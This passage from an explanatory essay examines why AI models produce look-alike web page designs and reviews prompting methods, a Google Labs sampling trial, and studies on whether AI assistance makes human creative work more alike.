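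On this view, control separates a risk from an accident. The model should be able to make the safe page, the unusual feature should suit this client better than it would suit another, and the rest of the page should support it. The misaligned elements that Claude produced for the CodeYam designer fail this test, but a poor record doesn't prove that success is impossible. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) agreed that AI wasn't writing good poetry at the time, but found the reason somewhat mysterious and rejected Chiang's view that the technology itself rules out good art.

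Researchers could test for control, though not for loss. They could ask a model for a daring page for each of twenty businesses, blank out the words and pictures, and have people match the pages to the businesses. Random matching would get one right on average. If people did no better, the daring pages would be as generic as the cream background. The researchers could also run each brief several times to see whether the model kept returning to one idea, as a designer with a firm view of the business might.

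Even if a model can't take a stylistic risk, the person who uses it can. Arielli (2024), in *From Tools to Authors*, quotes the artist Mario Klingemann, who compares AI to a piano and says that nobody would ask whether the piano is the artist. The comparison understates how much a model contributes, since a piano doesn't propose tunes, but it rightly places any loss with the user. In its design instructions, Anthropic tells Claude to take aesthetic risks, but a baker who publishes a black page may lose customers over it. Publishing the page without looking at it is a business risk but not a decision about style. If the baker compares it with a cream page and decides that black suits the bakery better, the baker has chosen the style, even though a model made both pages.

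## Can the same models produce varied and distinctive work?

The same models can produce more varied pages if a person or a program chooses a design direction before the model writes any code. Forbidding the usual look works much less well. There is little evidence on whether the more varied pages are also distinctive, meaning that they suit one subject better than another. Much of the advice on getting varied designs comes from AI companies that publish no tests of it.

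### Forbidding a look

Anthropic reports that telling Claude Opus 4.8 "don't use cream", or asking it for something clean and minimal, tends to make it switch to another fixed palette. Similarly, when frequently used character names were banned in AI fiction, other names became common in their place.

The four palettes used earlier to illustrate tuning show how this can happen. After tuning, the model made 64% of its pages cream, 27% white, 8% green and 1% navy. If a ban removes cream and leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged, white rises to 75%, green to 22% and navy to 3%. The chance that two pages share a colour rises from 49% to 61%, so the ban changes the look but reduces the variety. If the other three colours had been equally likely, the ban would have increased variety, because two pages would then match only a third of the time.

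Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still includes a prompt for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that lists Inter, Roboto, Arial and purple gradients as things to avoid. The prompt also warns that Claude tends to converge on other common choices instead, such as the typeface Space Grotesk. Banning Space Grotesk as well might only lead Claude to converge on another typeface. In its advice on formatting text on the same page, Anthropic recommends telling Claude what to do rather than what not to do.

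A ban on purple is still useful to someone who dislikes the colour and wants a single page, but it is a poor way to make many pages differ from one another.

### Specifying a design or choosing one

Anthropic recommends two other methods for Opus 4.8, one of which is to specify a concrete alternative. Its example describes a landing page for a supplement brand called AEFRM, with five colour codes running from pale silver-grey to near-black, corners rounded by exactly 4 pixels, and a square sans-serif typeface with wide letter spacing. It also sets the order of the page's sections. According to Anthropic, the model follows such specifications precisely. It presumably follows poor ones too, such as the example's request for some text to be 4 to 6 pixels high, which is too small for most people to read.

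With this method, the variety has to come from the users. The bakery, the clinic and the bank will get different pages if their owners write different specifications, but each owner needs to know what they want and how to describe it. If thousands of people copied the AEFRM prompt and changed only the name, they would get thousands of silver-grey pages.

The other method is to have Claude propose four visual directions before it builds anything. Each consists of a background colour, an accent colour, a typeface and a one-line reason. The user picks one, and Claude builds only that. Anthropic recommends this method to developers who used to rely on temperature for variety, and says it produces meaningfully different directions across runs.

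A baker may recognise a good page without being able to describe one. Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, has the same difficulty with visual design. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), he suggests asking for "4 wildly different design directions" as mock-ups on one page. Mock-ups are easier to judge than colour codes, since few bakers can picture a colour from a code such as #44545B. Shihipar also has Claude interview him, one question at a time, before it builds anything.

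Even if the four directions differ from one another, Claude might suggest the same four for every bakery, which would give it four house styles instead of one. Running the request ten times and comparing the lists would test this. Most users might also pick the most familiar of the four, which could be tested by recording their choices. Anthropic gives no figures on either point.

### From named genres to the subject

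Anthropic packages its design advice as a skill, a file of instructions that Claude loads when a task calls for it. An early version of this skill, *Frontend Design*, bans the familiar typefaces and purple gradients, then tells Claude to "pick an extreme". It gives eleven examples, including "brutalist/raw", "art deco/geometric" and "retro-futuristic".

The early version also requires that no two designs be the same. Claude can't reliably follow that instruction, because it normally writes a page without seeing the pages it has made for other people.

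Picking a genre from a list can make pages more varied. If Claude chose evenly among the eleven, two pages would share a genre only 9% of the time. But the number of users limits how distinctive any one page can be. The plugin page for Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, which still describes choosing a direction such as brutalist or retro-futuristic, lists 1,134,112 installations. If each installation produced one page, an art deco page would stand out among cream ones but share its genre with about 100,000 others.

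Such a page is pastiche unless its subject calls for the genre, as a cinema in a 1930s building might call for art deco. The early skill tells Claude to consider the page's purpose and audience first, so the choice of genre needn't be arbitrary. But a model can write a plausible reason for almost any style, and a genre's name gives it little to work from except the genre's best-known features. Claude's brutalist attempt for the CodeYam designer had the style's rough look but little sign of a purpose.

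Anthropic later dropped the list. A revised version of *Frontend Design* has Claude identify the subject, the audience and the page's single purpose, then look for ideas in the subject's own materials, tools and language. For a bakery, that might mean the lettering on flour sacks or the timetable of a night's baking. Claude must also take one aesthetic risk that it can justify. If the client asks for a particular look, even the cream one, Claude follows the client's request.

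The revised skill includes no reason for removing the genres. One possible reason appears in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), where Shihipar writes that examples confine newer models to "a certain exploration space". He was discussing examples of how to use software tools, but a list of eleven genres could have the same effect.

The revised skill replaces the genres to try with three looks to avoid unless the brief calls for them: the cream page, a near-black page with a single acid-green or vermilion accent, and a newspaper-like layout with thin lines, square corners and dense columns. A copy of the skill from September 2026 shows that Anthropic has since added two more groups of habits. One is dividing content into identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows. The other is adding small touches whatever the subject, such as a label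 in spaced-out capitals above every heading and an arrow at the end of every link.

In that copy, Anthropic also acknowledges that the terracotta accent on cream pages is often close to #D97757, a colour it uses for Claude itself. This strengthens the link between the house style and the company's brand but still doesn't explain how the colour got into Claude's pages.

Some of the newer clichés resemble the early skill's advice. It recommended dominant colours with sharp accents, which describes the near-black page with one acid-green highlight, and its list of genres included "editorial/magazine", which is close to a newspaper layout. The skill was meant to prevent one stock look but may have helped to create these two. This is conjecture, since Claude may have had these habits anyway. Anthropic could check by giving the same model the same briefs with and without the early skill.

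The later versions also add a review before coding. Claude drafts a plan with four to six colours, typefaces and a layout. It then works through a similar brief to see whether it would produce a similar design, and revises whatever looks generic. For the bakery, it might imagine a florist's page, find cream and serifs in both plans, and change them.

This review could reduce repetition between subjects, but it does less to reduce repetition between runs on the same subject. Ten bakeries might each start with a plan for a cream-coloured page and end with the same design based on flour sacks. The skill suggests keeping notes on past designs where there is somewhere to store them, which would help a studio that uses Claude for many clients but not ten bakers who each use it separately.

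Anthropic has not published a comparison of the versions. The matching test suggested earlier, in which people try to pair unlabelled pages with businesses, would suit this question. If working from the subject leads to more distinctive pages than picking a genre, those pages should be easier to match.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.4

OpenAI published a guide, *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4*, in March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results* reproduces the guide's starter prompt and reports that OpenAI concedes the model tends to produce generic designs without clear instructions. OpenAI recommends choosing colours, typefaces and layout in advance, supplying pictures or mood boards as references, and using real content instead of placeholder text.

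The starter prompt bans some of the same things as Anthropic's, including Inter, Roboto, Arial and purple on white, but it gives more instructions on layout. On a landing page, the main image should run from edge to edge, and the first screen should usually hold only that image, the brand name, one headline, one short sentence and one group of buttons. The prompt bans statistics, badges and floating labels from the first screen, and allows cards only where the user interacts with them.

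These rules would remove much of what Shadeed and others complain about, such as the pill-shaped label and the row of impressive figures. But pages that follow them would also resemble each other. A bakery and a bank that both used the prompt would each get a large brand name over a full-width photograph. The photographs would differ, but a measure weighted mostly towards layout, such as Design Creativity Bench, could well score the two pages as more alike than before.

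One rule in the prompt is directly about distinctiveness. If the first screen could belong to another brand once the navigation bar is removed, "the branding is too weak". The rule is meant to catch designs like Shadeed's Ledgerly page, which served a coffee roaster just as well. But a page can pass just by displaying the brand name prominently, which OpenAI also asks for. A bakery's name in giant letters would stop the page from belonging to another brand, even if the design behind it would suit any business. Removing the name as well would make the test stricter.

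OpenAI also advises starting GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning level, because more computation doesn't always improve a design. Nearly all the models in Design Creativity Bench ran at their highest level, but it is unknown whether this affected how varied their designs were. The OpenAI models in that study are also newer than GPT-5.4.

### Asking for several answers at once

The request for four directions resembles verbalized sampling, a prompting method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. A model asked for bakery palettes might reply with cream at 0.4, white at 0.3, green at 0.2 and navy at 0.1. The user or a program then picks one, for instance by a random draw weighted by those probabilities.

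A model asked for one palette in ten separate requests can answer cream every time, but a model asked for several palettes at once has to include others, because a list that repeated cream would be a strange reply. If the probabilities it states are close to the palettes' shares before tuning, choosing at random with those probabilities restores the lost variety. In the example, navy would rise from 1% of pages back to 10%.

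However, Zhang, Bui and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model writes out can differ from the ones it uses to pick tokens. The method can still be useful, because even a draw with the wrong probabilities will sometimes pick navy.

This change of prompt improved the balance of variety and quality in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' tests on poems. Poems are short, so writing several and discarding all but one takes few tokens. A finished web page takes far more. For design, it makes more sense to generate several short descriptions and build only the chosen one.

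### The Google Labs experiment

Zhang, Bui and colleagues, who work at Google Labs, built and tested such a system. Before the model writes any code, it proposes three themes, labelled safe, premium and experimental. Each theme fixes a main colour, a light or dark background, the typefaces for headings and text, and how rounded the corners are. The model also gives each theme a weight for how typical it is, and a separate program picks a theme at random. The probability of picking theme *k* is

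*q*<sub>k</sub> = *p*<sub>k</sub><sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>1/τ</sup>,

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the theme's weight, scaled so that the three add up to 1, and τ is a temperature.

Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 2, the power 1/τ is a half, so the program takes the square root of each weight and gets 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. Dividing each by their sum, 1.60, gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The experimental theme's chance has doubled from 10% to 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, it would fall to 2%.

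Unlike ordinary temperature, this one affects only the choice of theme, so a daring theme doesn't bring a higher risk of misplaced brackets.

A second version of the system varies the pictures instead of the theme. The model proposes three prompts for an image generator, and the program picks one in the same way. For a page about breakfast, one prompt might describe overnight oats on a pale oak table, and another might describe a close-up of a mason jar.

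The main test used 83 short briefs that left the style open. The researchers had the system make each page five times for phones and five times for desktop computers, at each of five temperatures. They compared the results with pages from the same model without the extra step. Pages that the ordinary model made for the same brief had an average screenshot similarity of 0.677. A larger language model also judged 830 pairs of pages at each setting, each pair containing one page with sampling and one without:

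| Temperature | Similarity, themes varied | Judge preferred varied theme / ordinary page | Similarity, pictures varied | Judge preferred varied picture / ordinary page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.656 | 33.6% / 41.3% | 0.659 | 40.1% / 33.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.609 | 36.1% / 38.8% | 0.662 | 42.8% / 32.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.584 | 34.1% / 40.1% | 0.667 | 33.1% / 38.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.544 | 38.8% / 35.3% | 0.672 | 35.2% / 36.6% |
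| 5.0 | 0.544 | 35.1% / 38.8% | 0.673 | 34.1% / 38.9% |

The remaining pairs were mostly ties. Varying the theme at a temperature of 2 reduced the similarity between pages from 0.68 to 0.54. Raising the temperature further added no more variety because the program was already picking all three themes fairly often.

The researchers also report that the program picked an average of 2.87 of the three themes per brief at this temperature. That figure is less impressive than the fall in similarity. Five random draws from three equally likely themes would cover only 2.6 on average, so the count presumably pools the five phone and five desktop pages for each brief. Ten draws will nearly always cover most of a list of three, even if the themes are alike, so the evidence that the themes differed comes from the screenshots.

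The judge preferred pages with varied themes to ordinary ones only at a temperature of 2, by 322 comparisons to 293. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. At a temperature of 5, the pages were just as varied, but the judge preferred the ordinary ones. It is safer to conclude that varied themes were about as good as ordinary ones, or slightly worse, than that 2 is the best temperature.

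The most cautious setting, 0.5, did worst, although it picks the safe theme most often. This suggests that committing to a written theme changes the page even when the theme is conventional. Zhang, Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of proposing themes from the effect of choosing among them.

Varied pictures had almost the opposite result. They hardly changed how similar whole screens were, but at a temperature of 1 the judge preferred them by 355 comparisons to 268. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, though it comes from the best of five settings and each brief was judged ten times. On 85 more detailed briefs, pictures did best at a temperature of 1.5, so a developer can't simply copy the setting from one kind of work to another. The judge was a language model, and no professional designers checked its preferences.

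The themes changed colours, typefaces and corners far more than structure. The code of the varied pages remained relatively similar, which fits what a theme specifies. The gain in variety might therefore be small by the measure in Design Creativity Bench. Someone who wants different layouts for the bakery and the bank would need to have the model propose layouts too.

One of the paper's examples is the home screen of a meditation app. Without sampling, all five runs produced a light sage-green page with headings in the serif typeface Newsreader. When both themes and pictures were varied, some runs stayed close to that design, while others produced a muted slate-green page or a dark, night-time one. These pages are more varied, but a night sky is still a predictable picture for meditation. The model also generates the experimental theme, which is meant to be unusual, so that theme may be a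 stock aesthetic too.

### A trial with real users

Zhang, Bui and colleagues then tried the system on a live design platform for nearly two months. They randomly assigned a tenth of users to the version with sampling and another tenth to the ordinary version. The trial covered 3.39 million tasks in 719,882 projects. The sampling version varied themes at a temperature of 1.5 and pictures at 2. When the researchers had tested themes and pictures separately, the judge had preferred the ordinary pages at both settings.

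| Measure | Ordinary version | With sampling | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down ratings per 1,000 screens | 0.197 | 0.168 | −14.6% (−32.8 to +3.5) |
| Conversations with a correction | 37.91% | 38.05% | +0.4% (−2.0 to +2.7) |
| Daily users, added up over all days | 247,399 | 244,249 | −1.3% (−2.5 to −0.1) |
| Tasks finished within 100 seconds | 71.71% | 70.80% | −1.3% (−2.2 to −0.3) |
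| Server errors | 0.762% | 0.799% | +4.9% (+0.1 to +9.6) |

The fall in negative ratings is promising but uncertain. The interval around the estimate includes zero, and users rarely rate screens. One group gave 430 thumbs-down and the other gave 366, each from more than two million screens. The estimate was a decrease in six of eight weekly groups of users, and both before and after Google upgraded the platform's main model. The interval was wide in each period, but the result is worth testing in another trial.

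Users in both groups asked for corrections about equally often, according to a language model's labels for 87,416 conversations, which nobody checked against human labels. Users were also no more likely to export their designs for further work.

Daily users fell by 1.3%. The researchers caution that they would need data on returning users, and on how evenly the two groups started out, before calling this a loss of users. The fall could also be due to chance, because their table has 17 measures and they didn't adjust the intervals for that. Roughly one interval would be expected to exclude zero even if sampling had no effect. The intervals for daily users, task speed and server errors all do, and all three changes are unfavourable. A small slowdown is easy to believe, because the extra step takes time.

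The trial did not measure how varied the users' pages were. It mainly shows that a company can add this step without provoking many complaints. Users also had little opportunity to notice the main benefit. A baker who gets a green page instead of a cream one doesn't see the thousands of other pages that the cream one would have resembled, and so has no reason to rate the green one higher.

### Tools that ask before they build

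In the Google system, a program makes the choice. Shin and colleagues propose that the tool present the choice to the user instead. They base this proposal on a review of 63 articles, posts and papers about vibe coding and a week of trying six tools.

They divide the process into stages. The user picks a tool and describes the site in ordinary language. The model writes the code and the tool displays the page. The user then asks for changes, perhaps many times, and may publish the site. The model makes most of the design choices when it writes the code, though in principle the user can override them by asking for changes.

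Shin and colleagues give several reasons why people often keep the first design a model produces. Seeing one plausible page makes it harder to imagine a different one, which is called design fixation. Users without design training may doubt their own judgement when the page looks professional. Changing code they don't understand is also risky, because a request for a bolder header may break something that worked. The evidence comes mostly from people's accounts of their own experience, so it shows that these problems can occur but doesn't establish how common they are.

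The earlier Japanese example shows how a default can survive this stage. A model asked for a landing page for a Japanese retail chain may produce plenty of white space, plain sans-serif type and a large opening image. The models' output described this style as a Japanese preference, so a user who didn't know that Japanese sites tend to be dense would have had a reason to keep it.

Shin and colleagues' remedy is "productive friction", a deliberate pause in which the user has to think about a choice. If someone asks for a website for a café in São Paulo, the tool should first show contrasting mood boards, perhaps one with bright patterns and another based on the city's architecture, and ask which is closer to the café's atmosphere, rather than immediately produce the minimalist page that coffee shops use around the world.

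For companies, they suggest a tool that compares each new page with the company's existing designs. If the company normally uses sharp edges and the draft has rounded corners, the tool would flag the difference and offer to change them. They also propose a menu of styles beside the button that generates the page, each drawn from a particular tradition, such as Korean ink painting.

That last idea has the same problem as "art deco" and "brutalist". A plumber who picks Korean ink from a menu may still get a pastiche. The mood boards carry a similar risk, since a model trained mainly on stock pictures of São Paulo could offer the café owner only clichés. The owner might also prefer the minimalist page, and the tool should allow that. Asking about the café itself, such as who comes in and what they order, might lead to a more distinctive page than offering ready-made looks.

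Some products already do part of this. Of the six tools, Replit asked for more detail when a prompt was too short. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes an instruction telling Claude to ask the user before adding sections or content to a design. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's skill has Claude confirm the subject with the client if the brief doesn't identify it.

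The proposal is largely untested. Shin and colleagues report no trial of it, and the Google trial offers only limited evidence because its users didn't make the choice. That trial does suggest some caution about delay. If a slightly slower tool put off even a few people, one that asks three questions first might put off more, or users might click the first option to get past the questions.

A proper trial would randomly assign people to a tool that builds immediately, one that asks questions first, or one that picks a design direction at random. Researchers would then compare how varied each group's finished sites were, how many people gave up, and how well the sites suited their businesses. The random version matters because it might produce as much variety as asking does. If so, the case for asking would depend on whether it gave owners pages that suited them better.

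## Does AI make people's own work more alike, and what is lost?

In most experiments, people who took ideas or drafts from AI produced more similar work than people working on their own. The effect can shrink or reverse when people write the final version themselves, or when they are compared with people who see one another's ideas. The experiments used short tasks, mostly in writing, and none tested web pages.

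### Borrowed plots

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in Britain write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence plot idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. The writers couldn't reword the request or paste the ideas into their stories. Of the writers who could ask for ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

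Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Stories by writers who could ask for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable the story was. The writers who had done worst on a short creativity test beforehand gained most, and those who had done best gained little.

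Doshi and Hauser measured sameness by comparing each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher with up to five, than when people worked alone. The scores of people working alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were about a tenth of that range. This is a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

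The stories had become more like GPT-4's ideas. GPT-4 generated every idea for a sea story from the same one-sentence request, which probably gave many writers similar plots to start from.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using AI, but if all of them use it, readers get a narrower range of stories. A baker with a cream website is in a similar position. The page may be the best one the baker could get, and the baker bears almost none of the harm caused by its looking like other people's.

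### An example everyone had seen

Designers can become fixated on AI pictures too. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some experience of visual design, mostly students, to sketch as many avatars for a kind, caring chatbot as they could in 20 minutes. All saw the same example avatar, which had 14 noticeable features. A third had no other help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023.

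The researchers' estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features when people had no help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. Sketches also overlapped slightly more with Midjourney. About 83% of the other participants had drawn nothing of the same kind as a given sketch, compared with about 86% when people had no help.

The evidence on other effects is weaker. Midjourney users probably drew fewer sketches and fewer kinds of sketch, but both estimates' intervals are also consistent with no effect. Image search did almost as much harm as Midjourney, so looking at finished pictures may be a problem whether a person or an AI made them. Some participants also shifted from fixating on the example to copying Midjourney's pictures.

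### After the help stops

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested whether the effect continues after the help stops. They asked 460 people to think of creative uses for ordinary objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, in two-minute rounds. In each of the first three rounds, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and a third had no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help.

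While people were getting help, the groups' pooled ideas were about equally varied, but among people who saw strategies, the ideas within each person's list were already more alike. People who saw GPT-4o's ideas don't seem to have relied on them much, since on average they submitted nearly two fewer ideas than they were shown.

In the final round, people who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas than those who had never had help. Each person's list remained less varied, and ideas were now more alike across the group. People who had seen ready-made ideas showed no clear change.

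This casts doubt on the hope that a tool that coaches people will do less harm than one that gives them answers. But GPT-4o based its strategies on SCAMPER, an existing brainstorming checklist that tells people to substitute, combine or adapt things. No group received the checklist from a teacher or a book, so the similarity may come from sharing a method rather than from AI. The final round also came only minutes after the help ended. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer study, *Creative Scar without Generative AI*, in which similarity also persisted after people lost access to AI.

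### Pooling the early studies

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI did somewhat better on creativity than people without it (Hedges' *g* = 0.27, a difference measured in standard deviations), but their work was much less varied (*g* = −0.86). If the variety scores follow a bell curve, about 80% of works made without AI stand out from their group more than a typical work made with AI does.

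The figure for variety is much less secure than the size of the collection suggests, because it rests on six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants in total. Two of the six experiments come from Doshi and Hauser. Judging by its title and Holzner and colleagues' classification, another of the four studies compares people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, which doesn't test whether AI makes people's own work more alike. When Holzner and colleagues removed the most extreme of the six results, the estimate shrank to −0.66 but remained clearly negative.

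Holzner and colleagues' estimate for variety does not include the best-known contrary result, an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues that is described below. They did include that experiment in their comparison of people's creativity with AI's.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) lists further support, including a 2024 study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike than those of people working without it. The review also mentions that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's did, but those GPT-4 essays were written by the model alone, so this is only weak evidence of how AI affects people's own writing.

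### AI as an outside voice

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found that AI made people's ideas more varied. The researchers asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for the same kinds of object. Before submitting an idea, each person ranked six examples. In one condition, all six came from the people who had just done the task. In others, ideas from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, replaced a few or many of the human ideas. Each submission became an example for the next people, in chains that restarted after 20 people.

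People who saw many AI ideas collectively produced more varied ideas than people who saw only human examples, but their ideas were no more original. Seeing a few AI ideas made little or no difference. Whether the researchers labelled the AI ideas as AI-generated also had little effect on variety.

When people saw only each other's ideas, the typical distance between ideas fell by 0.39 points on a 100-point scale with each step along the chain. It rose by 0.14 to 0.18 points per step when the examples included many AI ideas. This was because people had been copying one another, and ChatGPT interrupted that by supplying ideas from outside the group.

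Doshi and Hauser's comparison group worked alone, without anyone else's plots to copy, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. AI ideas can make work more alike than if people worked in isolation, but less alike than if they borrowed from each other. Web designers borrow a lot from published pages, templates and libraries, so neither comparison group describes them well.

The volunteers also saw the AI ideas without asking for them or working with ChatGPT to develop them. They had to rank the examples before answering, which may have encouraged them to look for something different.

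Other studies have reported similar benefits from mixing people and AI. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups with both performed best at a guessing task while keeping their guesses highly varied.

### Who writes the final version

Nguyen and colleagues tested more ways of dividing the work than any of the earlier experiments. Their participants either wrote stories of three to five sentences or proposed hypotheses about odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the night sky. The researchers collected 50 answers for each of eight tasks in each of eleven arrangements, 4,400 in all. In five of those arrangements, all the AI help came from a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3:

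| Ideas | First draft | Final version | Variety if everyone worked this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | AI | Far below people alone |
| AI | AI | Person | Below people alone |
| Person | Person | AI | Below people alone |
| Person | AI | AI | Below the arrangement in the next row |
| AI | Person | Person | Above people alone for hypotheses, slightly below for stories |

Work generally stayed more varied when a person wrote the final version. A writer who starts from an AI plot still chooses the events, details and words, whereas a model that polishes a person's draft can overwrite those choices. But many users have an incentive to let the model write the final version. In the researchers' first comparison, copying the model's answer saved the most effort and raised quality ratings the most, but it also reduced variety the most.

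Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how variety changes as more people adopt a tool. Let *H* be the average difference between two works made without AI, *A* the average difference between two works made with it, and *D* the average difference between one of each. If a share *x* of people use AI, two works picked at random differ on average by

(1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *D*.

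Suppose *H* is 0.60, *A* is 0.50 and *D* is 0.65. With no AI, the average difference is 0.60. If a quarter of people use AI, it rises to 0.61, because their work differs more from non-users' work than non-users' work differs from each other's. It returns to 0.60 when half use AI and falls to 0.50 when everyone does. AI can therefore increase variety when few people use it but reduce variety once most people do. Several of the study's curves peaked at partial adoption. However, the researchers simulated adoption by mixing answers from the different arrangements and didn't observe people deciding whether to use AI.

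People's work was also more varied in most arrangements when the software drew on five models and a range of invented personas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also argues for varied personas to remedy the loss of variety that Doshi and Hauser found. Part of that loss may have come from giving everyone plots from the same source.

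*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most of this research, a person leads the work and AI assists. Vibe coding usually reverses those roles, since the user supplies a sentence or two and the model writes the page. Nguyen and colleagues found the least variety in the arrangements most like vibe coding, so the story experiments may understate how much AI makes websites alike.

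### Artists who adopted image generators

Records from art-sharing sites cover months of voluntary work, whereas experiments last minutes. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than four million works by over 50,000 people on one large site. They identified about 5,800 artists who had adopted image generators and compared changes in their work with changes in other artists' work over the same period.

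The adopters posted far more pictures. After six months, viewers marked a picture as a favourite in about 3% of views, up from 2% before. Their pictures' subjects became less novel on average, though the most novel subjects became somewhat more novel. Visual style became less novel, both on average and among the most novel pictures.

The higher peak is partly to be expected because the adopters posted more. If each picture has a 1% chance of showing something very unusual, an artist who posts ten pictures has about a 10% chance of at least one such picture, and one who posts twenty has about an 18% chance. This makes the result for style more striking, because the adopters' most unusual styles were less unusual than before, even with many more attempts.

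*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (2025) looks more closely at what artists depict, using data on 31,076 artists up to December 2023. Zhou, Lee and Gu turned a description of each picture's subject into an embedding and found the smallest convex shape enclosing all the embeddings. They counted pictures at the corners of that shape as novel. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, the shape grew faster for artists who used AI than for similar artists who didn't.

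The total number of novel pictures rose because AI users made so many more pictures, even though a smaller share of each user's pictures was novel. Novel work also came from more people. Among AI users, the most prolific tenth of contributors made nearly 35% of the novel pictures before image generators arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among non-users, that share stayed above 30%.

This measure doesn't account for the pictures inside the shape. A site could fill up with lighthouses without changing the shape, as long as a few people kept drawing something odd. Zhou and colleagues also left out visual style because they wanted to study people's ideas. Their result is therefore compatible with the range of subjects widening while the typical picture looks more and more like its neighbours.

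### Does fashion correct sameness?

Once people recognise a look as AI's, those who can avoid it often do. The web designers Naz Hamid and Ethan Marcotte both redesigned their own sites in 2026, during the reaction against recognisable AI styles. Marcotte coined the term "responsive web design" for pages that rearrange themselves to fit any screen. Before AI, designers blamed responsive design, among other pressures, for similar layouts.

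Such redesigns add some variety, but the number of people who make them limits how much. Suppose 100 businesses all have cream websites, 80 made by a model and 20 by designers. If each designer switches to a look no other site has, the chance that two randomly chosen sites match falls from 100% to 64%. If all 20 switch to the same new look, it falls to 68%. The other 80 owners may not know or care that cream has become a cliché.

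Those 80 sites are likely to change when the company behind the model changes its defaults, and new sites will then tend to change together, as seems to have happened when Claude's typical page went from purple to cream. Fashion can change styles over time without making them more varied at any one time, so pages from 2026 look quite different from those of 2025 even though new pages within either year may vary very little.

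Alternatives to an overused look can also become defaults, as the typefaces Playfair Display and Fraunces did. If models learn from admired new sites, they will repeat each new alternative too. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens, or whether it happens at all in web design.

The reaction hurts people who never used AI. Those who chose cream and rusty orange years ago, as the blogger Nick Heer apparently did, must now either keep a look that visitors may think AI made or give up one they liked.

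### Brands, places and cultural stagnation

For a business, the obvious loss is recognition. A visitor who can't tell a dry cleaner's page from a coffee roaster's has no visual reason to remember either. This matters less for a neighbourhood bakery, which people know by its street, window and bread. They may visit its website only to check the opening hours. A company that exists only online has little besides its pages, name and product to distinguish it. None of the studies above measured whether customers remember or trust a business less when its site looks like others.

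The loss of regional styles is easier to miss. Imagine two cities with the same number of sites, where every site in one is dense with information and every site in the other is sparse. Two sites picked at random from the combined set differ half the time. If both cities change to an even mixture of dense and sparse sites, two random sites still differ half the time, so overall variety is unchanged, but neither city has its own style any more. A study of regional styles would therefore have to compare places as well as calculate an average for the whole web. The sparse pages that models generated with Japanese taste as the stated reason are one example of the problem, and there is no good estimate of how common it is.

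Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University who works on AI and art, argues in Fortune that AI can narrow culture even before models are trained on AI output. He cites the picture loops that Hintze and colleagues ran, which drifted towards stock scenes although nobody retrained the models. He thinks repeatedly summarising and regenerating material is enough to narrow it, because only what is familiar and easy to describe survives, and that retraining on the results would narrow it further.

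The loops had no people in them to reject a dull picture, so they can't establish that culture is stagnating. Ashkinaze and colleagues' chains also complicate the argument, because people in them converged when they saw only human ideas and stopped converging when they saw many of ChatGPT's. The records from art sites partly support Elgammal. AI users' styles narrowed, as he would expect, but together they explored a wider range of subjects, which is the opposite of stagnation.

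His argument is hard to test because stagnation happens over decades, and the art data cover a little over two years and end in 2023, before most people had used an image generator. Measuring variety at any one moment wouldn't show stagnation either, because a culture could lose variety and still change quickly, as fashions do, or keep its variety and produce nothing new.

### The case for convention

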